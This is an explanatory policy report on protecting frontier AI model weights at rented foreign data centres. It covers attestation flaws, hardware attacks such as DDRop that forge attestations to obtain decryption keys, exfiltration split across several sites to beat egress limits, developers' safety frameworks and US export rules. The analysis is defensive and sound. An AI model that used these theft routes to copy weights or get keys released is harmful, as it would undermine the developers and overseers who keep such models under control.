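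Attestation doesn't prove where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who found that an attacker can divert a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one without the client noticing. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A developer that has promised to keep a model in one country needs other evidence of location.

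Once a machine has the key, it decrypts the weights inside protected memory. Confidential computing hardware encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the partner's software never holds. Recent Nvidia systems also encrypt the links between the processor and the GPUs and between GPUs. The partner's administrators therefore shouldn't be able to read what is in the machine. The chips must work on unencrypted numbers, however, so Thiergart and colleagues want them to resist tampering. The developer still has to trust the chip makers' designs and the partner's guards.

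Engineers sometimes need access to a running model, for example to update it. From SL3 upwards, RAND recommends that several people approve such access and that the engineers work through software that makes copying hard. Thiergart and colleagues require approval from two people and suggest splitting a key between them so that neither can act alone. They also want two cleared people in the secure area at all times and an escort for every vendor. Under these rules the developer doesn't have to trust any one person, but it still has to trust that two people won't collude. At a rented site, at least one of the two should work for the developer, because two of the partner's local employees would share an employer and be subject to the same government.

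Experts also disagree about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some told RAND that weights can't be secure unless that number is cut to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

The site should log every access to the weights. An administrator who can edit the log can hide a theft, so RAND adds hardware protection for logs at SL4. A developer can also have a copy of each entry sent to its own systems as the entry is written. The developer still has to trust the partner for some records, such as who entered the building and who replaced which part.

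Finally, the developer deletes the weights when it retires the model or leaves the site. It can't prove that no copy remains on the partner's disks, but if the site only ever stored encrypted copies, the developer can make them all unreadable by destroying the key. This doesn't help if someone has already taken the key or the decrypted weights.

### What confidential computing doesn't protect

In 2024 the experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step for protecting weights, but it wasn't ready for production. It is now in use, though not yet routine. VentureBeat cites a survey by an industry consortium and the research firm IDC in which 18% of organisations used it in production and 57% were piloting it. Most respondents (84%) had difficulty checking attestations. The survey covered organisations in general, so frontier developers may be further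 ahead.

The technology protects data from whoever runs the machine's software. It can't stop the partner from switching the machine off, or a customer from training an imitation on the model's answers. In Nvidia's design, it also depends on a protected virtual machine on the main processor, which holds the sensitive code and configures the GPU. As *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) points out, an attacker who breaks into that virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection too.

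The biggest gap is physical access. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the design protects against the cloud company as the operator of the software but relies on it as the keeper of the hardware. For this reason, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes confidential cloud services as essentially joint products of a chip maker and a cloud provider. A developer that buys such a service still relies on its partner's guards and technicians.

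### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers published several physical attacks of this kind in 2025. In TEE.fail and Battering RAM, they fitted a small device between a server's processor and its memory modules and used it to extract secrets from protected memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the design of the memory encryption. Identical data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, and an attacker can exploit the repetition. Only a change to the processor hardware would fix this.

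The Hacker News (2025) reported that TEE.fail can also defeat Nvidia's GPU protection, using attestation keys taken from a processor. There was no evidence at the time that anyone had used the attack outside research.

A stronger attack followed in September 2026. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a device that stops a server's memory from updating, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. On Intel's system, they could read another customer's protected memory and forge an attestation. A stricter optional mode prevents the reading but not the forgery. The parts cost $159, and installing the device takes minutes. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), earlier attacks on the current generation of memory could only observe memory traffic, and had to slow the memory down to do so.

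The forged attestation is the more serious result for model weights. A developer's key server would accept the forged report and release the key to a machine the attacker controls. The developer can reduce this risk by releasing keys only to listed machines, but a technician at the site could tamper with one of those.

DDRop requires control of the server's software and brief access to its hardware. A burglar would rarely have both, but a rogue employee of the cloud partner might. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention tampering during shipment and access compelled by a government. The risk of compelled access abroad depends on the host country's law and on how far its agencies respect it.

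The manufacturers say their products were never meant to stop such attacks. After TEE.fail, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) stated that the company planned no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) likewise left its earlier out-of-scope statement unchanged. Both replies match what the companies had already published about their designs, but they mean that a developer can't expect a software update to solve the problem. The developer's best protection for now is a well-guarded building, and *TEE Anchor* says cloud data centres resist these attacks better for that reason.

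Some recent attacks use only software and need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) demonstrates that a malicious cloud host can read and change protected memory on AMD machines, or forge attestations. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that extracts the root secret behind attestation on an older generation of AMD servers. *SKYFALL* shows that privileged software can leak data from AMD's protected virtual machines. AMD listed that flaw in the public register of vulnerabilities, so it evidently considers software attacks in scope.

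A partner's administrator could in principle carry out a software attack through the control plane from another country, so guards at the data centre wouldn't help. The developer can defend against this by requiring current chips and prompt updates, and by withholding keys from machines that are out of date.

Thiergart and colleagues want GPUs that can protect themselves without depending on the main processor, which current Nvidia chips can't do. They warn that such features take years to develop, so developers need to press chip makers for them well in advance.

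### Shared buildings and local contractors

Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, argue that colocation makes spying and tampering easier for a foreign intelligence service. A Chinese company could rent space in the same building as an American developer, then plant a listening device or swap a part. Short-term local contractors regularly replace servers, and landlords rarely disclose their other tenants. Shah and Feldman think tampering is much easier overseas, where American regulators have little reach.

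Their figures don't show how exposed frontier models are. They put colocation at more than 90% of the world's public data centres but only about a fifth of computing capacity, so it seems to be most common at smaller sites. A large training run usually has a site or cluster to itself, so a developer is unlikely to train its best model one rack away from a Chinese tenant, as they imagine. A small inference site in a rented hall is a more plausible target. Developers may be using such sites without knowing it if their cloud partner leases the space.

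A neighbour would also need more than a nearby rack to steal a model. To use DDRop, for instance, a spy would have to open the developer's server and control its software. Side-channel attacks, which infer a machine's secrets from its power use or electromagnetic emissions, suit a neighbour better. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS, which consulted 21 security experts, says today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against these attacks. But an attacker would normally use such measurements to get an encryption key, and would still have to copy the weights.

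The argument about contractors is stronger. Technicians already have the physical access that the 2025 and 2026 attacks require, and a few minutes can be enough. But this risk exists in Texas as well as in Kuala Lumpur, and Shah and Feldman do not compare incidents at home and abroad. IAPS also calls sites outside the West especially vulnerable. That judgement is reasonable for countries with hostile or intrusive intelligence services, but it has little bearing on Germany or Australia.

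Shah and Feldman cite no case in which someone stole model weights through a shared building. RAND counts one or arguably two leaks of a leading model, and the articles it cites concern Meta and the French developer Mistral. Both leaks came through people who had received the weights with the company's permission, not through a break-in at a data centre. For now, the case against colocation therefore rests on what an attacker could do. But the lack of known cases is only weak evidence of safety, because states' operations often go undetected for years.

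The remedies are cheap enough to justify on that basis. Shah and Feldman recommend that developers find out who their neighbours are, and that regulators set standards for entry, staff screening and the hardware brought into a building. A developer can ask for its neighbours' identities in its contract with the cloud partner.

### How fast can the weights leave?

Model weights are unusually large for secrets. Nobody can memorise them, and IAPS considers them "uniquely defensible" for that reason. An egress limit caps the rate at which data can leave the protected network, which makes files this large slow to steal. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it still holds if an attacker controls the software and nobody notices the theft.

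Transferring two terabytes (16 trillion bits) takes about 44 hours at 100 megabits a second (Mbit/s) and about 185 days at 1 Mbit/s.

Storing the same weights at several sites weakens the limit on outgoing data, because a thief can take a different part of the file from each site. If ten sites each have a limit of 1 Mbit/s, a thief can take data at a combined 10 Mbit/s and have the whole model in about 19 days.

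| Limit at each site | One site | Ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 19 days | 44 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 19 days |

To keep the full 185 days, the developer would have to share 1 Mbit/s among all ten sites, or 0.1 Mbit/s each. It should therefore choose the total first, divide it among the sites, and lower every site's share when it opens a new site.

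These times assume that the thief wants an exact copy and can use the whole connection. A thief who accepted a slightly worse model could store each number in 4 bits instead of 16 and finish in a quarter of the time. Legitimate traffic would slow the theft because it takes up part of the limit. Replacing the model also helps the defender. If the developer changes the weights and deletes the old ones everywhere after three months, a thief who needs 185 days will have copied only about half of the old weights.

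The main objection to limiting outgoing bandwidth is that customers' answers use the same connection. An answer written at 100 words a second takes about 4,800 bits a second, at six bytes a word, so a limit of 1 Mbit/s allows only about 200 answers at a time. The planned Queensland campus could hold about a million older GPUs, and if each wrote one answer at a time, the site would need 4.8 gigabits a second. Two terabytes could leave through that connection in 56 minutes. If the site compressed its text to a quarter of the size and lowered the limit to match, this would still take under four hours.

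This may explain some of the "heated debate" that RAND found among its experts. Some thought limits on output were very useful and easy to work under, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. A research site that sends out only short results can operate under a very low limit, but a large commercial site can't. Most of the capacity that developers are renting abroad is for commercial inference.

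Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that other controls are needed otherwise. They suggest removing a model's hidden reasoning from its answers before the answers leave the protected area, and tracking how much data leaves. At a commercial site, the developer could compare the outgoing data with the answers customers received and investigate any excess.

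A limit on outgoing data also has to cover every network connection out of the site. IAPS points out that weights could leave through the management network, the separate connection that operators use to control machines. At a rented site, that network belongs to the cloud partner, which may run it from another country, so the developer needs the partner's agreement to limit the data leaving through it. No network limit can stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, and a drive the size of a stick of chewing gum can hold 2 terabytes.

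Using several cloud partners makes it harder to limit the total amount of data that leaves. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude, and each can limit only the traffic leaving its own sites. A thief with access to two of these clouds could take half the weights from each, slowly enough that neither provider would notice anything suspicious. Only Anthropic can set a limit across all three.

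## What security standards do developers set, and do they bind the cloud partner?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework describing how they intend to secure model weights. These frameworks commit only the companies that wrote them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft will limit how fast Claude's weights can leave their sites only if they have agreed to, and the same applies to any other protection on rented machines. A cloud partner's duties come from its contract with the developer, which is usually secret, and from any law that applies to the partner.

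### What the three frameworks require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026. The company calls the policy voluntary, and separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first promise in Anthropic's own plan is to maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, introduced in 2025, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons.

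The current policy doesn't list the security controls in that package. In October 2024, Anthropic published a fuller, non-binding list of planned controls, which is still on its website (Anthropic, 2026). Under that plan, employees would get only temporary access to weights, after giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders, audit its cloud settings and sweep its premises for listening devices. The list covers Anthropic's own employees, laptops, software and cloud accounts, but has no item on a cloud partner's staff.

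Despite the similar name, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is weaker against insiders than RAND's SL3. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, but since May 2025 ASL-3 has excluded both "sophisticated insiders" and state-compromised insiders from the threats it covers. It already excluded states that specifically target Anthropic.

Anthropic thinks the industry needs roughly SL4 for models that could replace the rare specialists needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. For the weapons case, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For automated research, it promises ambitious security research projects and complete logs of its critical development work, but it doesn't promise SL4 in either case.

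Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, for models that could cause severe harm by assisting with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

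Google DeepMind adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the specific measures, so a site could meet Google's level 3 without, for example, the dedicated machines that RAND recommends. For weapons and hacking, Google DeepMind goes no higher than level 2+. It argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal the model. States might want a model that is good at hacking, but Google DeepMind expects defenders to adapt and thinks higher security would hold back innovation too much. The hacking argument is weaker, because a state could use stolen weights before defenders had adapted.

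OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs layered defences that include data centre security, encryption, strict limits on access and independent audits. OpenAI says only that its practices protect against "external and internal adversaries", and doesn't use a RAND level or exclude any attacker. That sounds broader than Anthropic's standard, but when a standard doesn't specify how strong an attacker a company should be able to stop, it is hard to show that the company has failed to meet it.

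| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 | 2, April 2025 |
| Main standard | ASL-3 | Level 2+ | High |
| Trigger | Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | Severe harm through weapons, hacking or manipulation | High capability in any of three areas |
| For stronger models | About SL4, as advice to the industry | Level 3 or 4 | Halt until OpenAI specifies a Critical standard |
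| Attackers left out | Sophisticated or state-compromised insiders, and states that target Anthropic | No list, but 2+ isn't aimed at states | None named |
| Weights on a partner's machines | An officer reviews major contracts | No specific rule | General vetting of suppliers |

All three frameworks have the least detail in the last row. Google DeepMind's gap matters least for now because Google runs its own cloud regions, but Google planned to take OpenAI's place at Nscale's British project. OpenAI promises "continuous vetting and monitoring of third-party suppliers" without singling out the companies that host its models.

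### What the developers have changed since 2025

Anthropic said it narrowed ASL-3 in May 2025 because the weapons scenario that worried it involved many people using a model without safeguards, and it thought a jailbreak (a trick for getting around the safeguards) was a more likely cause than theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing the model. That second point is less convincing for a rented site, where the partner's technicians and administrators, whom Anthropic doesn't hire or supervise, are also possible thieves. Anthropic hasn't said whether it counted them.

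The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy. The first version, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic now commits to delay in narrower circumstances, mainly when it has a clear lead over competitors or when all of them can show strong safety measures. It still says it would consider pausing in other cases.

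Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. This is a better argument against a unilateral pause than against strong security. SL4 would take time and money, but a developer could build towards it without stopping all its work. Weak security at the company with the best model also helps anyone trying to steal that model, regardless of how well other companies protect theirs.

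A less prominent change matters more for models hosted abroad. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to document how a model would meet the ASL-3 criteria even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Version 3.4 has no equivalent explicit public commitment, though Anthropic may still keep such documents, and its review of contracts may cover some of the same ground.

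OpenAI hasn't rewritten its framework in the same way, but in August 2026 it concluded that its Astra model might have Critical hacking ability, and so had to apply a part of the framework it had left unfinished. The framework calls for OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified the necessary safeguards and security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, had pointed out that OpenAI still hadn't specified its responses to the Critical level.

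OpenAI had already paused some training after a security incident. It then required stricter isolation and network controls for all work involving Astra, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Some training and testing continued because it met the new rules, but many other jobs stayed on hold. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

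Whether this counts as a halt is debatable. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, but this judgement did not cover theft of the weights. OpenAI may have an internal Critical standard for protecting weights, but the April 2025 framework doesn't contain one that outsiders could compare with what the company did. OpenAI promised in August to revise the framework.

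Google DeepMind moved the other way and raised its recommendation for dangerous misuse to level 2+ in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment of the update, welcomes this but notes that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. A broad exception also lets Google DeepMind accept less than the recommended level if its security matches or exceeds what other companies apply to similar models. If every developer used that exception, they could all end up with weak security, and each could justify it by citing the others.

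### How a developer's promise reaches the partner

A developer can bind its cloud partner most directly through their contract. The contract could require the partner to screen technicians, have two people approve any access to the model weights, report a breach within hours and impose the same terms on landlords and subcontractors. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the company's scaling policy, but the results of these reviews are not public. Anthropic's announcements of its Amazon deal cover money, power and chip types but include no security terms.

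A partner may also influence what the developer can publish. Anthropic issues a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its security measures, and it can redact material to meet "contractual obligations with third parties". It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. Amazon could therefore insist on keeping a weakness at its site confidential, and readers might learn only that something had been redacted.

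Technical design can replace some contract terms. For example, if only Anthropic holds the decryption key, it doesn't have to rely on Amazon's promise not to read the disks. The announcements of the expansion in Asia and Europe don't cover who holds the keys.

Developers also rely on audits. A large cloud provider can't easily let thousands of customers tour its data centres, so it usually gives them reports from an independent auditor. A customer as large as Anthropic could negotiate more than that. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions "access controls and inspections" for the buildings that host its models, but doesn't specify who carries out the inspections or whether they cover every rented site.

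Finally, the developer needs the right to withdraw a model, for instance after discovering a flaw in the partner's security. The contract would have to specify how quickly the partner must stop serving the model and delete its copies, and what happens to customers who have paid for access. None of the three frameworks includes a deadline for withdrawal. A developer that holds the decryption key could refuse to release it to any more machines, but a machine already running the model has the decrypted weights in memory until someone shuts it down.

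### What cloud certificates test

Cloud providers usually answer questions about security with certificates. ISO 27001, SOC 2 and FedRAMP are among the best known, and OpenAI says its own practices align with all three.

| Certificate | What it tests | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 | Whether an organisation has a working system for finding security risks, choosing controls and reviewing them | An accredited certification body |
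| SOC 2 | Whether a company's controls meet general criteria for security and, optionally, matters such as availability and privacy. A Type II report tests them over several months | An accounting firm |
| FedRAMP | Whether a cloud service has the controls that the US government requires for low-, moderate- or high-impact data | An independent assessor, then a federal authority |

These checks are useful because an auditor may find that former employees still have accounts, that nobody reads the logs or that a data centre admits visitors without checking them. A partner that couldn't pass would be a bad choice for storing model weights.

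But companies and governments created these schemes to protect ordinary business and government data, so none of them tests whether a top state hacking team could copy a 2-terabyte file. Under ISO 27001, the organisation decides which risks it will accept and which parts of the business the certificate covers. In a SOC 2 audit, the company describes its own controls and the auditor tests them. A provider could therefore pass both without treating a foreign intelligence service as a likely attacker.

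FedRAMP's high level comes closest, because it has hundreds of detailed controls, including some against insiders. But it covers only unclassified data, and the US government keeps classified data on separate systems with stricter rules. FedRAMP is therefore unlikely to be enough for model weights that foreign spies want, since the government doesn't consider it enough for the material those spies want most.

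A cloud provider's certifications can also vary by location. Amazon's ISO and SOC audits include regions outside the United States, but its FedRAMP authorisations are for American regions. A developer's own certification doesn't cover its host either. OpenAI has SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification for its own security programme, but these would be little evidence of physical security at a data centre it rented in Sydney.

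### When a published plan becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a plan that includes how it protects "unreleased" weights from unauthorised changes or transfers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than Anthropic's average minimum payment to Amazon per hour.

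The law doesn't set a security level. A developer with a vague plan has little to violate, and it can weaken the plan if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. "Unreleased" weights are presumably those that the developer hasn't made public, which would include the weights of a model that customers can use but can't download. If the word covered only models that aren't yet on sale, this part of the law would hardly apply to commercial inference.

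The safety document that the law enforces may not be a developer's best-known one. Anthropic covers SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, so California can't automatically penalise it for breaking a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Similarly, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework in May as its plan under California and EU rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to encryption, detailed logs and approval by several people for access to weights, but the document doesn't include a RAND security level or a Critical security standard.

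The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper, requiring adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a recognised way to show compliance. Signatories must define which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups, and keep a register of the devices and locations that store the weights. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

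Anthropic has signed the code, which is somewhat at odds with the exclusions in ASL-3 but doesn't strictly contradict them, because Anthropic could defend against ordinary insiders and exclude only sophisticated ones. The Commission would have to decide whether that is adequate for a model that the partner's engineers can access.

Both laws should cover weights at sites abroad, because they regulate the developer and its model rather than a particular building. A copy in India is the same model that Anthropic sells in California and Germany, and anyone who steals it could use it against people in either place. Enforcement would be harder than at home, because Californian and European officials can demand documents from the developer but can't enter an Indian data centre on their own authority. No public case seems to have tested either law on a foreign site.

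Neither law makes the cloud partner responsible for a customer's weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop models, so they may have duties under both laws, but only for their own models. A specialist such as Nscale, which rents out machines and doesn't train frontier models, falls outside this part of both laws.

### A Claude model in an Amazon region in Asia

If a Claude model needs ASL-3 protection, Anthropic's promise to provide it applies on Amazon Bedrock in India as it does in the United States, because Anthropic's current policy has no exemption for rented machines. Amazon has made no public promise to meet ASL-3.

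Amazon's user guide for Bedrock has described a setup in which Amazon copies each model into accounts that its own staff run and the model's developer can't access. This protects customers, because Anthropic can't read their questions. But if Claude in India runs this way, Anthropic's engineers can't monitor the weights there, and Anthropic's rules about which of its employees may use the weights don't affect Amazon's copies.

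| Duty | Who carries it | What isn't public |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain ASL-3 protections | Anthropic | Which controls apply at Amazon's site |
| Guard the building and screen technicians | Amazon | Whether the screening would catch someone working for a state |
| Limit which administrators can reach the weights | Amazon, on the Bedrock design | How many can, and whether two people must approve |
| Hold the decryption key | Unclear | The whole arrangement |
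| Install urgent security updates | Amazon for its machines, Anthropic for its own code | Deadlines |
| Withdraw the model | Anthropic presumably decides, and Amazon deletes the copies | How fast, and with what proof |
| Follow a published plan under SB 53 and the EU code | Anthropic | How the plan applies to each foreign site |

Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 so that it no longer requires protection against the people best placed to steal this model. An Amazon engineer who could carry out the DDRop attack on protected memory would be a sophisticated insider, and one acting under pressure from an intelligence service would be a state-compromised insider. Anthropic could argue that "insider" means only its own employees, in which case the engineer would count as an outsider and the standard might apply. The current policy doesn't settle the question. Anthropic may also have stronger protections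 in practice than its policy requires.

If such an engineer copied the weights, Amazon would probably be the first to find out. Its contract with Anthropic would determine how soon it had to tell Anthropic, but that deadline isn't public. Under the EU code, Anthropic would have to report the theft within five days of learning of it, so a slow warning from Amazon would also delay that report. California would require a report of the theft itself only if it led to death or injury.

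## What does the United States require before AI chips and models go abroad?

Amazon needs a US export licence to install AI chips in its own data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), but not to install the same chips in its own data centres in India. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of technology with possible military uses, makes these rules. Its latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It tightens control over data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies and formally ends an earlier plan to license AI chips worldwide.

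### How an export licence works

An export licence is permission for a particular shipment or series of shipments. A company tells the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) what it wants to send, how much, to whom and for what use. BIS consults the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, then approves the application, refuses it, or approves it with conditions such as guards, inspections and regular reports. BIS publishes its starting position for each kind of case, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or case-by-case review.

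Whether a chip needs a licence depends partly on its computing power. BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the peak trillions of calculations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. The strictest category starts at 4,800, and Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800. The rating doesn't depend on the manufacturer, so Amazon's recent Trainium chips should be in the same category.

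Whether a licence is needed also depends on the destination. Sending equipment abroad is an export even if the sender owns the site receiving it, so an American cloud company can need a licence to send chips to its own data centre. The controls still apply after delivery, so moving a chip to another country or handing it to a new user in the same country can need a licence too. Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but the United States claims authority over them because their production relies on American technology. The November rule kept the worldwide scope of that claim, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

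A developer that rents machines usually leaves the licensing to its cloud partner, which buys and ships the chips. A developer that leases a building and installs its own chips must handle the licensing itself. This makes no difference in Australia, where a licence isn't normally needed, but it would matter a great deal in the Gulf.

### How renting a chip differs from shipping one

In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS advised that selling computing power through the cloud wasn't subject to export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy H100s could therefore rent them in Malaysia. BIS similarly considered that letting foreigners use software on an American server wasn't an export if they didn't download it or receive its code.

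On that reasoning, Anthropic exports nothing when Claude answers a question from Frankfurt on a machine in Texas. But if Anthropic copies the weights to a machine in Frankfurt, it has sent the model itself abroad. The two arrangements look the same to the customer but can have different legal consequences.

The November rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they are for a data centre that will supply more than 12 million TPP to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is low, equivalent to about 760 H100s (which need roughly 1 megawatt) or about 300 of the newer B200s. The rule doesn't declare remote access to be an export.

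A data centre that takes on such customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence. Operators already serving them above the threshold must get one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

Splitting the work between sites doesn't necessarily avoid the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds up the computing power at "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. Cloud regions often work similarly, so a provider might have to count several of them together.

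This could affect a frontier developer with no Chinese customers of its own. Suppose Anthropic serves Claude from an Amazon region in Asia where Amazon also rents chips to a Chinese company. If Amazon failed to get a licence for that rental, BIS could restrict new chips for the region, which would slow Anthropic's expansion there. A developer with two partners in the region could expand with the other one instead. If it has only one, it can ask for a contractual promise that the partner is checking its customers, but it can't easily check them itself.

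The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users, because BIS thinks they don't pose the same threat to national security. That exemption looks hard to enforce because the same chip can rank videos and later help train a language model, and the data centre's operator may not be able to tell which it is doing, especially if the customer encrypts its work.

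Lawyers and officials also disagree about what the law was before November. Wiley says American controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where the chips themselves would have needed a licence. Morrison Foerster says the new rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier arrangements were legal. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said China had been exploiting such loopholes for years. His complaint fits Wiley's reading better, because exploiting a loophole is legal.

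### The rules in December 2026

The November rule restored an older licence requirement for countries in three BIS country groups, which cover China, Russia, most of the Gulf and others. It also extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips on to China. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent don't need a licence for those five countries if the exporter files reports.

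| Where the chips are going | American cloud company | Other operator |
|---|---|---|
| Most of Europe, Japan, Australia, India | No general licence requirement | No general licence requirement |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | No licence, but reports | Licence |
| UAE, Saudi Arabia | Licence | Licence |
| China, Macau | Licence | Licence |
| Anywhere, for a company with a parent in China or Macau | Licence | Licence |
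| Anywhere, for a data centre renting over 12 million TPP to such companies | Licence | Licence |

The exemption for American companies gives them an advantage as cloud partners in Southeast Asia. Amazon can add chips in Singapore and report them, while Nscale, which is British, would have to apply and wait. A developer in a hurry would have good reason to choose Amazon. The rule, which BIS wrote to prevent diversion, may therefore also leave developers with fewer partners.

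The licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China is older, but its status was unclear for more than a year. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that a subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence wherever it is, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). The article also reported that Chinese firms might have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months, though Trump administration officials disagreed about whether this gap in the rules had ever existed.

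In January 2026 a rule in the Federal Register replaced the presumption of denial for exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China with case-by-case review. The exporter must certify that American customers have enough of the chips and that production for China won't take factory capacity from them. The Chinese buyer must show adequate security, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

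None of the rules in the table covers model weights. The November rule removed the only export category for them, along with the security conditions attached to it. American export law therefore sets no specific security standard for Amazon's copy of Claude in India, although general restrictions, such as those on helping foreign military intelligence, still apply.

### The 2024 scheme for approved data centres

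The category for model weights came from a plan that the Biden administration published in its last week, after two years of expanding controls. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and a year later extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, including the Gulf states. Every large order for Abu Dhabi or Riyadh then needed approval, and companies complained of long waits.

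In October 2024 BIS offered data centres a faster route by expanding its validated end-user scheme, under which it examines a recipient once and then lets suppliers ship to it without a separate licence each time. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State all had to approve a data centre. BIS could ask the host government for assurances, and operators had to agree to on-site inspections, extensive security measures and new reporting requirements. The regulations would then list the data centre by name and location.

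The review covered a particular data centre, so a cloud provider opening sites in many countries would have to repeat it for every site. It therefore suited a company with one large project better.

### The January 2025 diffusion rule

BIS tried to solve that problem with the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. BIS argued that advanced models could help people build weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks, but could also bring large benefits if trustworthy companies ran them securely. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

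The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed the requirement for trusted places. It listed 18 foreign countries and territories that would have easy access, including Australia, Britain, Germany, Japan, Norway and Taiwan. India, Portugal and the Gulf states weren't on the list. Licence applications for China and other countries under an arms embargo faced a presumption of denial.

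Countries in between had limits, set in TPP. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) contains the following figures, with the H100 equivalents worked out at about 15,800 TPP per chip:

| Limit | TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders for one company, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences for one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
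| The same company and country in 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

A government that gave the United States satisfactory assurances could double its country's limit of 50,000. The limits in the last two rows applied to "national" validated end users, companies that BIS would approve for one country at a time. Their chips didn't count towards the country's limit.

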